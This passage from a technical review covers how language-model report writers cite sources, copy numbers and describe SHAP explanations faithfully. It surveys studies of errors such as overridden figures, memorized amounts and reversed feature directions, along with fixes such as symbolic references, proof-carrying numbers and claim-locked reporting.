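| From the reference list | 400 | 0.367 | 0.625 | 0.225 |
| From the reference list | 1,500 | 0.580 | 0.604 | 0.328 |

Showing the agent more of each source made its claims more faithful, and with 1,500-character excerpts, the claims were equally faithful whether or not the sources were the expected ones. But longer excerpts did not help the agent cite more of the expected papers. The search found 43% of the expected papers and the agent cited over 90% of those, so it cited about 40% overall. Only a better search could raise that figure much.

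Chaganti treats the combined score as nearly flat when the sources come from a search, though the rise from 0.179 to 0.222 is statistically significant. The first 400 characters are mostly title and abstract, so the benefit may come from reaching the body of the paper rather than from the added length. Even in the best condition, 42% of cited claims lacked support. The model tested was very small, but the separation between search and writing applies to any system, because a model can't cite a document that the search didn't find.

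Correcting the draft afterward did not solve the problem either. In a separate test with shorter briefs, removing unsupported claims raised faithfulness from 0.437 to 0.689 but lowered the share of expected papers cited from 0.385 to 0.267, so the combined score hardly changed.

CyberRAG identified the attack correctly in 94.92% of cases with Llama 3.1 8B and retrieval, compared with 84.75% for simply taking the highest-scoring classifier's answer. Blefari and colleagues credit retrieval with much of the gain, but the baseline had no language model, so Llama might have corrected many of the errors without any documents. They did compare explanations written with and without retrieval. An LLM judge scored those with retrieval higher for all five models tested, and Llama's averaged 4.9 out of 5.

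The example report in the paper makes that score less reassuring. It labels an input a "high-confidence match" for SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands through a web form, but its summary lists zero SQL keywords and a low match with SQL syntax. The report also refers to "authoritative" sources without naming any.

### How much an LLM judge's score can show

In RAGTIME, human assessors and an LLM judge, Llama 3 70B, scored the same short reports. They ranked the systems in a similar order, with a Kendall correlation of 0.622 on the measure that combines support and coverage. Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs of systems ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders, so 0.622 means that, ignoring ties, the judge and the assessors agreed on about 81% of pairs.

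The two pipelines by Yeniterzi and Yeniterzi are one of the reversed pairs. The judge scored the one that writes from answers slightly higher, at 0.513 against 0.493. The human scores were far lower and favored the other pipeline, at 0.071 against 0.137. The human scores are also flawed, because an accident in assigning the work led to GPT-5 mini supplying about a third of the labels for whether a document supports a sentence. But the clustered reports have better sentence support whether the missing human labels are all counted as supported or all as unsupported.

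Other comparisons also show moderate agreement. Two annotators who classified AnalysisBank's claims agreed with Gemini 3 Flash nearly as often as with each other, but they often disagreed about which claims were new insights. Chaganti's two automatic judges, both small classifiers, agreed on 74.9% of claims. Nobody had compared either judge with human readers on that collection.

*MARGEN* (Koshkin, Dai and colleagues, 2025) relies on a judge to test an idea similar to AnalysisBank. The system extracts trees of hypotheses and evidence from consultants' slides and shows them to Claude 3.5 Sonnet as examples before it analyzes sales data. The judge clearly preferred reports written with the examples. Its scores correlated at 0.6 with the average of two human reviewers' scores, but on only 20 reports. When the judge scored reports one by one instead of in pairs, its scores correlated at just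 0.43 with its pairwise scores.

If an LLM judge scores one method much higher than another, that method is therefore probably better, but a difference of a few hundredths doesn't settle which is better. The score also doesn't measure what share of a report is right. A newer judge may do better, but someone needs to check it against human labels on the same kind of report.

### Failed searches and their signs

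An embedding search returns the nearest passages even if none of them is relevant, and AnalysisBank by default sets no minimum similarity. Warning signs are a best match that scores well below those for other questions, or the same few passages turning up for unrelated questions. A section written from such passages is general, and its citations only touch on the topic. The system should try other wordings of the query and, if that fails, state that it found nothing relevant. Three of the 122 reports by Wunderle and colleagues' system were empty, probably because the filter had deleted every sentence, but an empty report is easy to notice.

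**An off-topic passage** can look like a match because of shared wording. When Yang and colleagues searched the excerpts instead of the abstract signals, a sentence about a 6% rise in sales volume matched an excerpt about "a growth rate of 6% annually". The search therefore returned a method for calculating a growth rate from forecasts, which was useless for a rise that had already happened. A quick test is to remove the numbers and common terms and check whether the passage still answers the question.

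A retrieved passage may be out of date. In one case from *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), a memo gives October 28 as the date of an event, and a later website notice moves it to October 29. An answer that gives only the memo's date scores 0, and one that reports the conflict scores 1. A good report would also give October 29 as the current date, which requires the system to store a publication date with every passage. Age matters when a definition or schedule has been replaced, but an old trial remains valid evidence about the patients it studied.

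A retrieved snippet can be cut off from the context needed to interpret it. CyberRAG splits documents into pieces of 800 characters that overlap by 80, or about a dozen words. If a paper states that all its patients had heart failure and gives the result two sentences later, the split can separate them. A snippet may have lost its context if it contains a phrase such as "this group" with nothing to refer to, or a percentage with no stated population. The system can fetch the surrounding paragraph before writing, which is especially important when one agent summarizes passages for another that does not receive the original.

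### When a passage contradicts the computed result

Suppose the hospital's search returns an earlier trial, also invented, in which calls reduced 30-day readmissions from 15.0% (90 of 600 patients) to 9.0% (54 of 600). That is a drop of 6.0 percentage points, three times the 2.0 points in record A3. The abstract's wording is "calls cut readmissions by 40%".

The writing model could put the 40% where the hospital's own 22% belongs, particularly if its training also suggests that calls work well. It could call the new result "consistent with earlier research" and hide the difference, or treat the published trial as correct and the hospital's result as a mistake. Typical signs of these errors are a figure in the results section that matches no record and a conclusion stronger than the interval supports.

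The system should first check that the two figures measure the same thing. The 40% is a relative reduction, so the system should compare it with the 22% in A4, not the 2.0 points in A3. Patients in the earlier trial also started from a much higher readmission rate, 15.0% against 9.0%, which leaves more readmissions to prevent. If that trial included only patients with heart failure, or used nurses where the hospital used an automated service, the report should mention it.

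Next, code can test whether chance could explain the gap. The standard errors, which are the square roots in the interval formula, are 1.1 points for the hospital's trial and 1.9 for the earlier one. The difference between the two effects is

−2.0 − (−6.0) ± 1.96 × √(1.1² + 1.9²) = 4.0 ± 4.3 points

The interval, −0.3 to 8.3, includes zero, so the two trials don't clearly disagree. If it had excluded zero, someone should have checked the hospital's data and code for errors before publishing. If they found none, they should have kept the computed value, because the earlier trial is evidence about other patients and can't change how many of these patients came back.

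Instructions can help the model notice a conflict. One prompt in *ConflictScore* (2026) shows the model its earlier answer together with the conflicting evidence and asks it to reconsider. That prompt belongs to a multiple-choice test, where the model has to pick one side, but a report can give both findings:

> Of the patients who received calls, 7.0% were back in the hospital within 30 days, compared with 9.0% of those who did not. The difference is 2.0 percentage points, and the data are compatible with anything from 4.2 points fewer readmissions to 0.2 points more. An earlier trial found a larger drop, from 15.0% to 9.0%, in patients with a higher risk of readmission. Chance could explain the difference between the two trials.

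## Putting numbers into the text without changing them

The hospital's draft paragraph contains five figures from its result records and two from the earlier trial. If the language model writes these figures itself, it produces them token by token, like the words around them, and nothing forces the digits to match the records. They usually match, but a wrong figure is hard to notice because it looks just like a right one.

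### Why a model changes a supplied number

Training can make one value so likely that the model writes it even when the prompt contains another. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, altered facts in documents and asked models about them. One document gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a psychiatric drug, as 30 mg. Without the document, GPT-4o gave a wrong figure from its training, 20 mg. With the document, it answered 30 mg. When the researchers changed the document's figure to 45 mg, GPT-4o answered 45 mg, but when they changed it to 3, 12 or 300 mg, it went back to 20 mg.

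Across 1,294 questions, models used a document's value less often when it was far from their own answer or when they gave their own answer a high probability. When only the document was right, GPT-4o used its value in 90.3% of cases, kept its own answer in 4.1% and gave a third answer in the rest. GPT-4 followed the document more often when strictly told to use only the document than when invited to use its own judgment.

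Wu and colleagues counted a model as successful when it rejected a false document. A report writer should instead print the supplied value and, if it looks impossible, send it back to the analysis, because silently correcting it would hide the problem.

Newer models still override their sources, though mainly when they compare values. Ren (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, altered tables to contradict well-known facts, for example by listing Mont Blanc at 4,500 meters, below Monte Rosa's 4,634. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 then each answered 20 questions about which of two entries was larger or smaller. Given only the table, Sonnet followed it in 10 answers and Haiku in 8, and both gave the real-world fact in the rest. With tools for querying the table, Sonnet followed it in 18 answers and Haiku in all 20.

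Sonnet made no such errors when it looked up a single cell or added up a column. Starting the question with "According to the table below" helped in some cases, but Sonnet still answered that Egypt has more people than Yemen when the altered table showed the opposite. Comparing two figures is therefore riskier than looking them up, so code should make the comparison and store it as a separate record.

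A model may also recalculate a value that it should copy. In a problem from *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times that, or 498 pounds, but a note gives Alex's recorded weight as 497. In ten attempts each, Gemini 3.1 Pro used the recorded weight ten times, GPT-5.5 nine times and Claude Opus 4.7 three times. One problem is not enough to rank the models. A result record creates the same conflict when its percentage doesn't match its numerator and denominator, and code can catch that mismatch before the model starts writing.

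Old values left in the prompt can also interfere. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) uses texts that first give Thursday as the day of a meeting and then correct it to Monday. The control texts mention Thursday as the day of a dinner. In eight of nine models, the odds of continuing with Thursday instead of Monday were about 2 to 10 times higher after a corrected text than after a control. The models might still have answered Monday most of the time. Even so, if run 12 replaces run 11, it's safer to delete run 11's values from the prompt than to add a correction.

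### Memorized figures

Fine-tuning, or further training on a specialized collection of text, can teach a model particular figures along with a style. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, tested this with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a small open model. They fine-tuned one version on 1,000 examples of financial writing and another on 3,500 examples that also included finance questions and calculations. Each version summarized the same 240 financial texts, half of which contained no amounts of money. A program then looked for invented amounts:

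| Version | Summaries flagged, all texts | Summaries flagged, texts without amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.4% | 0.8% |
| Trained on financial writing | 82.5% | 96.7% |
| Also trained on questions and calculations | 90.8% | 90.0% |

The paper's abstract gives 98% for the last version, but its results tables give 90.8%. The program also flagged some amounts that the original model had copied correctly from company filings. The right-hand column is more reliable, because any amount of money in a summary is an addition if the source text contains none.

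Fine-tuned versions of the model repeated the same amounts in summaries of unrelated texts. The first version gave "USD 3.3 billion" in 37% of its summaries, and the second gave "USD 1011 million" in 50%. One source text reported that data center revenue had grown 142%. The original model repeated this figure, but the fine-tuned versions gave growth rates of 11% to 14% and included a revenue figure of USD 1.3 billion that was not in the text.

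Better arithmetic didn't prevent invented amounts. A version trained only on calculations got 32% of test calculations within 1% of the right answer, while the original model got none. Yet the version whose training included calculations invented the most amounts. To check whether the amount of training was responsible, Li and Liu trained another version on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone. It invented amounts in 64.6% of summaries, which suggests that the questions and calculations made the problem worse. But this version often repeated one sentence until it ran out of space, which left less room for inventions.

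These rates come from one small model, so they don't show how often large general-purpose models insert memorized figures. They do suggest checking any fine-tuned model for figures that recur in reports on unrelated data. Li and Liu recommend treating a figure as memorized if it appears in more than 10% of outputs, whatever the input. *Benford's Curse* (2025) traces some wrong numbers to a less visible cause, a preference for certain digits that models learn from their training text.

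### Slips in rounding, unit and scale

A model that paraphrases text may also change the numbers in it. *LinguDistill* (2026) describes a small model for reading images that turned 5.04 into 5 and 25.9 into 25. The second change is wrong even as rounding, since 25.9 rounds to 26.

Units and scales cause larger errors. If a table is headed "in thousands of dollars", an entry of 4,200 means $4.2 million, and a report that prints "$4,200" copies the digits correctly but is wrong by a factor of a thousand. In the hospital's case, the difference in record A3 is −2.0 percentage points. "Readmissions fell by 2%" uses the right digit, but many readers will take it as the relative change, which is 22% in record A4.

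*VeriFin* (2026) lists units and reporting periods among the things models struggle with in company filings. Its system compares a model's answer with the machine-readable facts attached to the filing, and gives no verdict if it can't find the facts it needs.

### Templates and symbolic references

The errors above are possible because the model writes the digits. Other methods give some or all of that work to code:

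| Method | Who chooses the number | Who writes the digits | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free copying | The model | The model | Any of the errors above |
| Fixed template | The template's author | Code | The template doesn't suit the result |
| Symbolic reference | The model | Code | The model picks the wrong reference or wording |
| Claim-bound token | The model | The model, and code checks them | The model leaves a number untagged or gets the wording wrong |

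Fixed templates work like the ones in Satyrn, except that the completed sentences go straight into the report. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) says that careful templates can rule out hallucinations, but that they take a lot of manual work for each subject and can sound robotic.

Their own method, SymGen, has the model write the template. The model receives the data as named fields and writes a field's name in double braces wherever its value belongs. For the hospital, it might write:

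> Of the patients who received calls, {{ A1.value }} were back in the hospital within 30 days, compared with {{ A2.value }} of those who did not.

Code then replaces the names with 7.0% and 9.0%. The model's training can't change these digits because the model never writes them. A reference can also contain a calculation, such as the sum of a basketball team's points in two quarters.

The researchers checked references in summaries of 20 basketball games. With GPT-3.5, 99.77% of the references pointed to the right field, and with GPT-4, 99.52% did. Adding the links afterward by searching the data for each number gave the right field only 35% and 46% of the time, because the same value can occur in many fields. The hospital's paragraph has this problem too, since 9.0% is both the hospital's rate without calls and the earlier trial's rate with them.

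In the worst case, 4% of SymGen's texts contained a reference that the code couldn't fill. Its basketball summaries also resembled human-written ones slightly less than ordinary model output did. In a test with 60 people, those who could point at a number to see its source took 20% less time to judge whether a summary was correct, but they were no better at finding errors.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 use SymGen to write obituaries of famous scientists from records that sometimes contained facts altered to contradict what the model had learned. By asking questions about the finished text, they recovered 71.8% of the supplied facts with SymGen and 69.1% without it. When the prompt included two examples, they recovered 78.6% with SymGen and 79.3% without it. Code inserts the altered value whatever the model has learned, so SymGen might be expected to help more than this.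 One possible explanation is that the SymGen obituaries left out slightly more facts.

SymGen also doesn't stop the model from typing a number directly, without a reference, so readers need a way to tell typed numbers from ones that code inserted.

### Proof-Carrying Numbers

Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, describes a protocol in which the model writes the digits, but the display software marks a number as verified only after comparing it with a stored value. Each stored value belongs to a claim record:

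c = ⟨claim_id, indicator, entity, time, v\*, u, m⟩

Here v\* is the reference value, u is its unit, and m is further information such as the dataset version. The hospital's record A1 would have "30-day readmission rate" as the indicator, "patients with calls" as the entity, 7.0 as the value, % as the unit, and run 12 under m.

The model writes each number inside a *claim-bound token*, a tag that names the record, such as `<claim id="A1">7.0</claim>`. A token can also name the policy for checking it, which is the set of matching rules that the software may use. With v̂ as the displayed number converted to the record's unit, the four rules are:

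- *Exact match:* v̂ = v\*.
- *Rounded match to d decimal places:* round_d(v̂) = round_d(v\*).
- *Alias match:* v̂ · s = v\* for some approved scale s. With s = 1,000, "3.2 thousand" matches 3,200.
- *Tolerance:* v̂ lies between v\* − max(δ, ρ|v\*|) and v\* + max(δ, ρ|v\*|), and the token includes a word such as "about". Here δ is the absolute margin and ρ the relative one.

A number is *verified* if its token matches the record under an allowed rule. If it has a token but fails this check, it is *flagged* and appears with a warning. A number without a token is *bare* and appears unmarked, whether or not it is correct.

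Solatorio proves several properties of these labels. A number is labeled verified if it has a valid token and matches its stored claim under an allowed rule, and otherwise it stays unverified. A stricter policy never verifies a number that a looser one rejects. The model can't fake the label by typing a check mark, because the display software assigns it. Checking time grows in proportion to the number of figures. If the data provider signs its claims digitally, the software can also detect tampering. Most of these properties follow directly from how the software works. The proofs don't show how often a model will tag its numbers.

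### When 5.7% may become 6%

The policy matters a great deal. In the paper's introduction, a model that gives the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 as 6% instead of 5.7% has made an error. In a later example, the same 6% is verified because the policy allows rounding to the nearest whole number. For a stored value of 5.7, the rules give:

| Number in the text | Exact match | One decimal place | Nearest whole number |
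|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7, tagged | Verified | Verified | Verified |
| 6, tagged | Flagged | Flagged | Verified |
| 6.4, tagged | Flagged | Flagged | Verified |
| 5.7, untagged | Bare | Bare | Bare |

The 6.4 passes because the formula rounds both numbers to 6 before comparing them. A safer rule would round only the stored value and require the text to show exactly that result, v̂ = round_d(v\*). The alias formula has a similar gap because it doesn't require the word "thousand" in the text, so a bare "3.2" inside a token would match 3,200.

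Requiring an exact match can be too strict. In Solatorio's sample implementation, the stored growth rate is 5.69201612823412, and the software flags the model's 5.69%. If a report contains many such warnings, readers will probably start to ignore them. Solatorio suggests that data providers publish a policy with their data on how closely numbers must match, such as exactly for drug doses and to one decimal place for economic growth. With the rule for economic growth, the software would accept 5.69% but still flag 6%.

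### Right numbers in the wrong places

Suppose the hospital's system tags both readmission rates correctly, but the model swaps the groups:

> Of the patients who received calls, 9.0% were back in the hospital within 30 days, compared with 7.0% of those who did not.

The 9.0 is tagged with record A2 and the 7.0 with A1, so the software verifies both, even with exact matching. Yet the sentence now reports more readmissions with calls than without. The records list the right groups, but the check compares only the values and ignores the rest of the sentence. SymGen would fail in the same way if the model swapped the two references.

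An exact match can reject a negative difference that the text reports correctly. Record A3 holds −2.0, so the 2.0 in "2.0 percentage points lower" fails. Ignoring the sign would fix that, but it would also let "2.0 percentage points higher" pass.

Code can reduce the risk of a swap by inserting the group's name from the same record as the value. Readers can also point at a verified number to see which group it belongs to, but only those who already have doubts are likely to do so.

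Solatorio accepts that the protocol can't guarantee sound reasoning, and warns that readers may take the mark as approval of the whole sentence. The other limits are mostly practical:

- The protocol depends on the model to tag its numbers. Solatorio writes that early experiments suggest models do this reasonably often, but gives no rate.
- It covers single stored values and doesn't yet check ratios or totals calculated from them.
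- It needs structured data from a trusted source, and an error in that data passes the check. The earlier trial's 15.0% comes from a passage, so someone would have to turn it into a claim first.
- Institutions may be reluctant to supply claims if they fear liability for how others use them.

### Fixing the whole claim before writing

*Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes *claim-locked reporting*, a method that leaves the model less to decide. Code first builds a list of claims, each with its source, numbers, direction and the strongest wording the report may use. Code also puts the numbers, group names and directions into the text, and the model writes only the sentences that connect them.

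They compared this with six other methods, using Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on reports about brain scans and summaries of clinical trials. They used each method to write several reports from the same results. The table shows how much the numbers in these reports overlapped, measured as the count of numbers two reports share divided by the count of all numbers in either.

| Method | Brain scans | Clinical trials |
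|---|---|---|
| Free writing | 32.3% | 74.7% |
| Instruction to be faithful | 26.0% | 85.9% |
| Fixed output format | 22.0% | 90.0% |
| Citations to blocks of evidence | 24.1% | 73.2% |
| Checking and rewriting the draft | 15.2% | 74.8% |
| Template with numbers chosen by the model | 61.1% | 79.5% |
| Claim-locked reporting | 98.5% | 100.0% |

High overlap is expected when code prints the numbers. The comparison with the template is more informative because code prints the numbers there too, but the model's choice of what to include still varies from run to run. The measure counts values within 5% of each other as equal, so it can't detect a change from 7.0 to 7.3, and it doesn't test whether the numbers are right. In a separate check of the trial summaries, Fan and colleagues found seriously misleading invented results in about 5.9% of the freely written summaries, 2.5% of the template summaries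 and none of the claim-locked summaries. Human readers of a sample also found no summary in which claim-locking had reversed the direction of the result.

Locking a claim can also keep together numbers that mislead when separated. One analysis found 10,041 brain connections that differed between obese and normal-weight people, but only 8 after adjusting for body mass index, which the researchers had used to define the groups. A report that gave only the first number would copy it correctly but still suggest that obesity had an effect separate from body mass index. The locked claim includes both numbers and rules out that interpretation.

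The method needs a list of claim types and risks for each field, and it repeats any error in the analysis. The trial test also left out studies that found no significant difference. Fan and colleagues write that such results need a neutral category that rules out any suggestion of benefit. The hospital's result would belong in this category because its interval includes zero.

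## Stating the direction and importance of results correctly

Suppose the hospital's report gives both readmission rates correctly and then says that follow-up calls were "the main reason patients stayed out of the hospital". Nobody calculated what the main reason was. Words such as "raised", "worked in your favor" and "most important" describe the direction or importance of a result, and the language model usually chooses them.

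Researchers have measured errors in direction and importance most closely in explanations of automated decisions. For example, a bank refuses a loan because its software estimates that the applicant may not repay it, and a language model writes a letter explaining why. The letter draws on SHAP values, which measure how much each input feature raised or lowered the software's prediction.

### What a SHAP value measures

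The following example is invented. A credit model uses two features, the length of the loan and the applicant's credit history. For one applicant, its predictions are:

| What the model knows | Predicted risk of default |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 30% |
| The loan is for 48 months | 50% |
| The credit history is good | 24% |
| Both | 40% |

Adding the loan length first raises the prediction by 20 percentage points, from 30% to 50%. Adding it second raises the prediction by 16 points, from 24% to 40%. Its SHAP value is the average, +18 points. Credit history lowers the prediction by 6 points if it comes first and by 10 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is −8. The starting 30% and the two SHAP values add up to the prediction: 30 + 18 − 8 = 40.

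With n features, the calculation averages over every order in which they could come:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the SHAP value of feature i, and the sum runs over every set S of the other features. |S| is the number of features in S, and f(S) is the model's prediction given only those features. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

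Most models need a value for every feature, so software that explains their predictions needs a rule for features it treats as unknown. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes two common rules, which are to fill the gap with values from a reference group or to average over cases that share the known features. The results agree only if the features are independent. The paper also cites a comparison of six explanation methods, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. "The most important factor" can therefore change with the method, so the result record should include both the method and the reference group.

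The record also has to include the outcome that a positive value supports. If the credit model predicted repayment instead of default, the loan length would have a SHAP value of −18.

### What the writing model receives

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) studies letters of this kind. One real applicant in its data asked for a 48-month loan and had a small checking account balance. The credit model predicted a 70% risk, and the threshold for refusal was 25%. The applicant's credit history was labeled "critical", but it lowered the predicted risk.

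The prompt for the letter describes the dataset and explains what SHAP values mean. It lists the applicant's features next to the averages among accepted applicants, and gives the predicted risk, the threshold, and the three features with the largest SHAP values, ignoring their signs. The model has up to 250 words to explain the decision to a non-technical reader and suggest what to do next.

The prompt forbids the model from printing the SHAP values. This makes the letter easier to read, but the applicant cannot tell if the letter reverses the direction of a feature's effect.

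### Value, sign and rank accuracy

Three measures test whether such a narrative is faithful to its input:

- *Value accuracy* is the share of stated feature values that match the data, such as the 48 months.
- *Sign accuracy* is the share of features that the narrative describes as pushing the prediction in the right direction.
- *Rank accuracy* is the share of features that the narrative puts in the right place in the order of importance.

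*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) gives an example narrative about a student's chances of passing an exam. The narrative gives 5 instead of 4 for how often the student goes out, says weekend drinking helps when its SHAP value is negative, and swaps the importance ranks of going out and past failures. Because the narrative covers only four features, these errors alone lower value and sign accuracy to 75% each and rank accuracy to 50%, since the swap misplaces two features.

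Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) automated the scoring in *How good is my story?*. They give the finished narrative, but not the SHAP values, to a second language model, the extraction model. It lists the rank, direction and value that the narrative gives for each feature, and code compares the list with the original data.

When a narrative doesn't include a feature's value, Van den Bulck and colleagues leave that feature out of the value score, while He and Martens count the value as correct. Under the second rule, a narrative with only the phrase "many absences" can't lose a point for the number.

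Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested the extraction with GPT-4o. They generated 60 faulty narratives by shuffling the SHAP values among the features, and the check flagged all 60. It also flagged 8 of 60 human-written narratives. Seven of these contained real mistakes or wording too vague to judge, which left one false alarm among 53 correct narratives. But shuffling moves at least two features, so there were several chances to catch each faulty narrative. The check may do worse when the only error is one wrong sign.

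Van den Bulck and colleagues used Grok 4.20 for extraction because its developer had not made any of the models that wrote the narratives. They checked 100 extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct. Only one of the six errors was in the sign.

### Favorable facts as reasons for refusal

The fairness study covers four sets of decisions. The first consists of real decisions on loan applications from 1970s Germany. The other three are hypothetical decisions based on a model's predictions: refusing promotion to Saudi employees predicted to leave, assigning remedial classes to Portuguese students predicted to fail, and rejecting law school applicants predicted to fail the bar exam. Van den Bulck and colleagues chose 100 people from each dataset who had received the unfavorable decision, and had five language models explain the decision to each person.

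The prediction models did not use protected attributes such as sex, age, race and health. The language models wrote under three conditions. The prompt disclosed the person's protected attributes, withheld them, or disclosed them with one changed, for example by presenting a woman as a man. With the attributes disclosed, the average accuracies were:

| Model | Value | Sign | Rank | Sign, German loans only |
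|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 92.7% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% | 81.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% | 60.5% |

GPT-4o mini copied 95.5% of the values correctly but got the direction right for only 71.2% of the features, compared with about half for guessing. Checking only the numbers would have missed most of its errors. All five models in the table are older or smaller than the best ones available in late 2026, so the table doesn't show the limits of current models.

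In 86% of all sign errors, the narrative presented a favorable feature as a reason for the unfavorable decision. The two smallest models did this with 51% to 59% of favorable features, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it with 3%. On the German loans, 43% of the sign errors involved three features that sound bad but lowered the predicted risk: no checking account, no known savings, and a "critical" credit history. GPT-4o mini never described these features correctly.

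An applicant who receives such a letter may spend months trying to fix something that had counted in their favor.

### Why the errors fall unequally

Van den Bulck and colleagues read the faulty narratives and found two mechanisms.

In one, the model follows its expectations instead of the SHAP value, much as models in the previous section replaced unlikely figures with familiar ones. Among the Saudi employees, 1 to 5 years of experience always counted in the person's favor. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, reasoning that more experience "correlates with stability and commitment". In an earlier experiment that supports this explanation, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reversed the signs in the input, and four models from 2024 restored the original direction for 15% to 31% of features.

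The other mechanism is that the model invents a reason because the input seems to offer none. For a third of the students, the three most important features all pointed toward passing. The threshold for remedial classes was a predicted risk of only 10%, so these features could lower a student's risk and still leave it above the threshold. An accurate letter would have explained that. Mistral Large and Ministral 14B sometimes presented the favorable features as problems instead, for example by telling students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past".

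GPT-4o mini also changed the facts. For employees who had received outside job offers, it wrote that they had few, and that this "might suggest a lack of confidence" in their current role.

A model can make more errors for women or young people without treating them differently, because the errors occur with particular feature values and some groups have those values more often. In the Saudi data, 53% of the women had 1 to 5 years of experience, compared with 26% of the men. GPT-4o mini therefore gave the right direction for the most important feature to 37% of women and 70% of men. The gap between age groups was similar, at 34% for employees aged 21 to 30 and 67% for older ones.

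The age label wasn't responsible, since accuracy stayed almost the same, at 32%, when the prompt presented the younger employees as older. Hiding the attributes wouldn't solve the problem, because the years of experience would still be in the prompt. It sometimes made things worse. GPT-4o mini invented the missing job offers in 20 of 38 cases when the prompt withheld the attributes, compared with 6 when it disclosed them.

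GPT-4.1 wrote less positively to boys than to girls about remedial classes, and presenting girls as boys made their letters only as positive as the boys' letters. Disclosing a protected attribute also changed which facts some readers received.

None of the 19 significant group differences in faithfulness came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1. Using either model with attributes withheld removed all significant differences between groups, including those in tone and content. With 100 people per dataset, though, the study could have missed smaller differences.

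### Adding a checker and a critic

Stronger models make fewer sign errors, but a system can also check for these errors and send the text back for correction. One such loop, built by He and Martens, was tested with five models on 100 narratives, each explaining four features. They deliberately started from the worst of four batches written by DeepSeek-V3, so about 30 of the narratives contained an error.

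The checker uses extraction to find features with the wrong value, sign or rank, but doesn't give the right answer. A critic adds instructions, such as to change a feature's influence from positive to negative. The rule-based critic is ordinary code that looks up the correct entry and fills in a fixed sentence. The model critic uses a language model to shorten these sentences. Some versions also have a coherence editor, a language model that suggests ways to improve the text's flow.

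The table shows how many narratives the check still flagged after two rounds of revision. In each row, one model filled all the roles.

| Model | Checker only | With model critic | With rule-based critic | With rule-based critic and coherence editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 | 5 | 7 | 24 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 8 | 5 | 41 |
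| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 13 | 12 | 35 |

The two critics performed almost equally, with 44 of 500 narratives flagged for the model critic and 42 for the rule-based one. The rule-based critic is the better choice because it costs less and can't introduce errors through its own wording. Either critic helped the three weaker models a lot, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did at least as well without one, probably because they could find the right answer in the SHAP values, which were still in the prompt.

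Instructions can also prevent a writer from fixing an error. One narrative listed its features in the right order but introduced the least important one with "most critically". The model critic's instructions were to reorder the sentences, which were already in the right order, and to change nothing else. The writer left the text unchanged, so the error remained.

Some flags were false alarms caused by vague wording. If one feature "slightly" improved a team's chances and another gave a "minor" boost, readers can't tell which mattered more. When given only the checker's general message, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes fixed this by stating the rank, as in "the second most impactful factor". He and Martens read the flagged narratives and concluded that the three versions without a coherence editor were about equally good for this model.

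In another setup, all five models extracted the information and voted on it. Voting reduced the flags for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 3 to 1 in the version with only a checker, but raised them from 5 to 9 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with the model critic, because weaker models outvoted DeepSeek on difficult cases.

The table understates the remaining errors to an unknown degree, because the same check is used to guide the revisions and to count the errors, so any error it misses is left out of the results. He and Martens didn't search the unflagged narratives for mistakes, relying on the earlier test in which extraction missed none.

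The coherence editor made the report less faithful to the results. For example, one of its suggestions was to group all the favorable factors together, which reads better but changes the factors' apparent order of importance. Any system that polishes text after checking it should therefore check it again.

### Readable explanations and faithful ones

The narratives so far explain a prediction using only the data and whatever the model learned in training. *NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026) adds retrieval. It predicts whether intensive-care patients with acute heart failure will die in the hospital. To explain a prediction, it combines SHAP values with the patient's clinical notes, entries from a standard medical vocabulary, and a table of danger thresholds for the 18 measurements it uses. Code writes the sections that list the measurements and their effects. Qwen2.5 14B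 then writes an interpretation, for example that low urine output suggests poor blood supply to the kidneys.

An LLM judge, gpt-oss-20b, compared these narratives with a plain text version of the SHAP values over 30 repeated runs. Scores range from 0 to 1:

| Criterion | Plain SHAP text | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
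| Help in making sense of the case | 0.270 | 0.793 |
| Average | 0.558 | 0.807 |

Nearly all of the improvement is in how sensible and helpful the text seemed. Faithfulness accounts for only 0.002 of the 0.249-point rise in the average. The faithfulness score is also hard to interpret, because the judge gave a direct printout of the SHAP values 0.753 when it should be almost perfectly faithful. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that variation in the SHAP values between runs may have affected this score.

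In a separate check, the narratives gave the name, value and direction of a required feature correctly 71.8% of the time. Some of the shortfall may again come from the method, because the check compared each narrative with recalculated SHAP values that differed slightly from the ones the writer had received.

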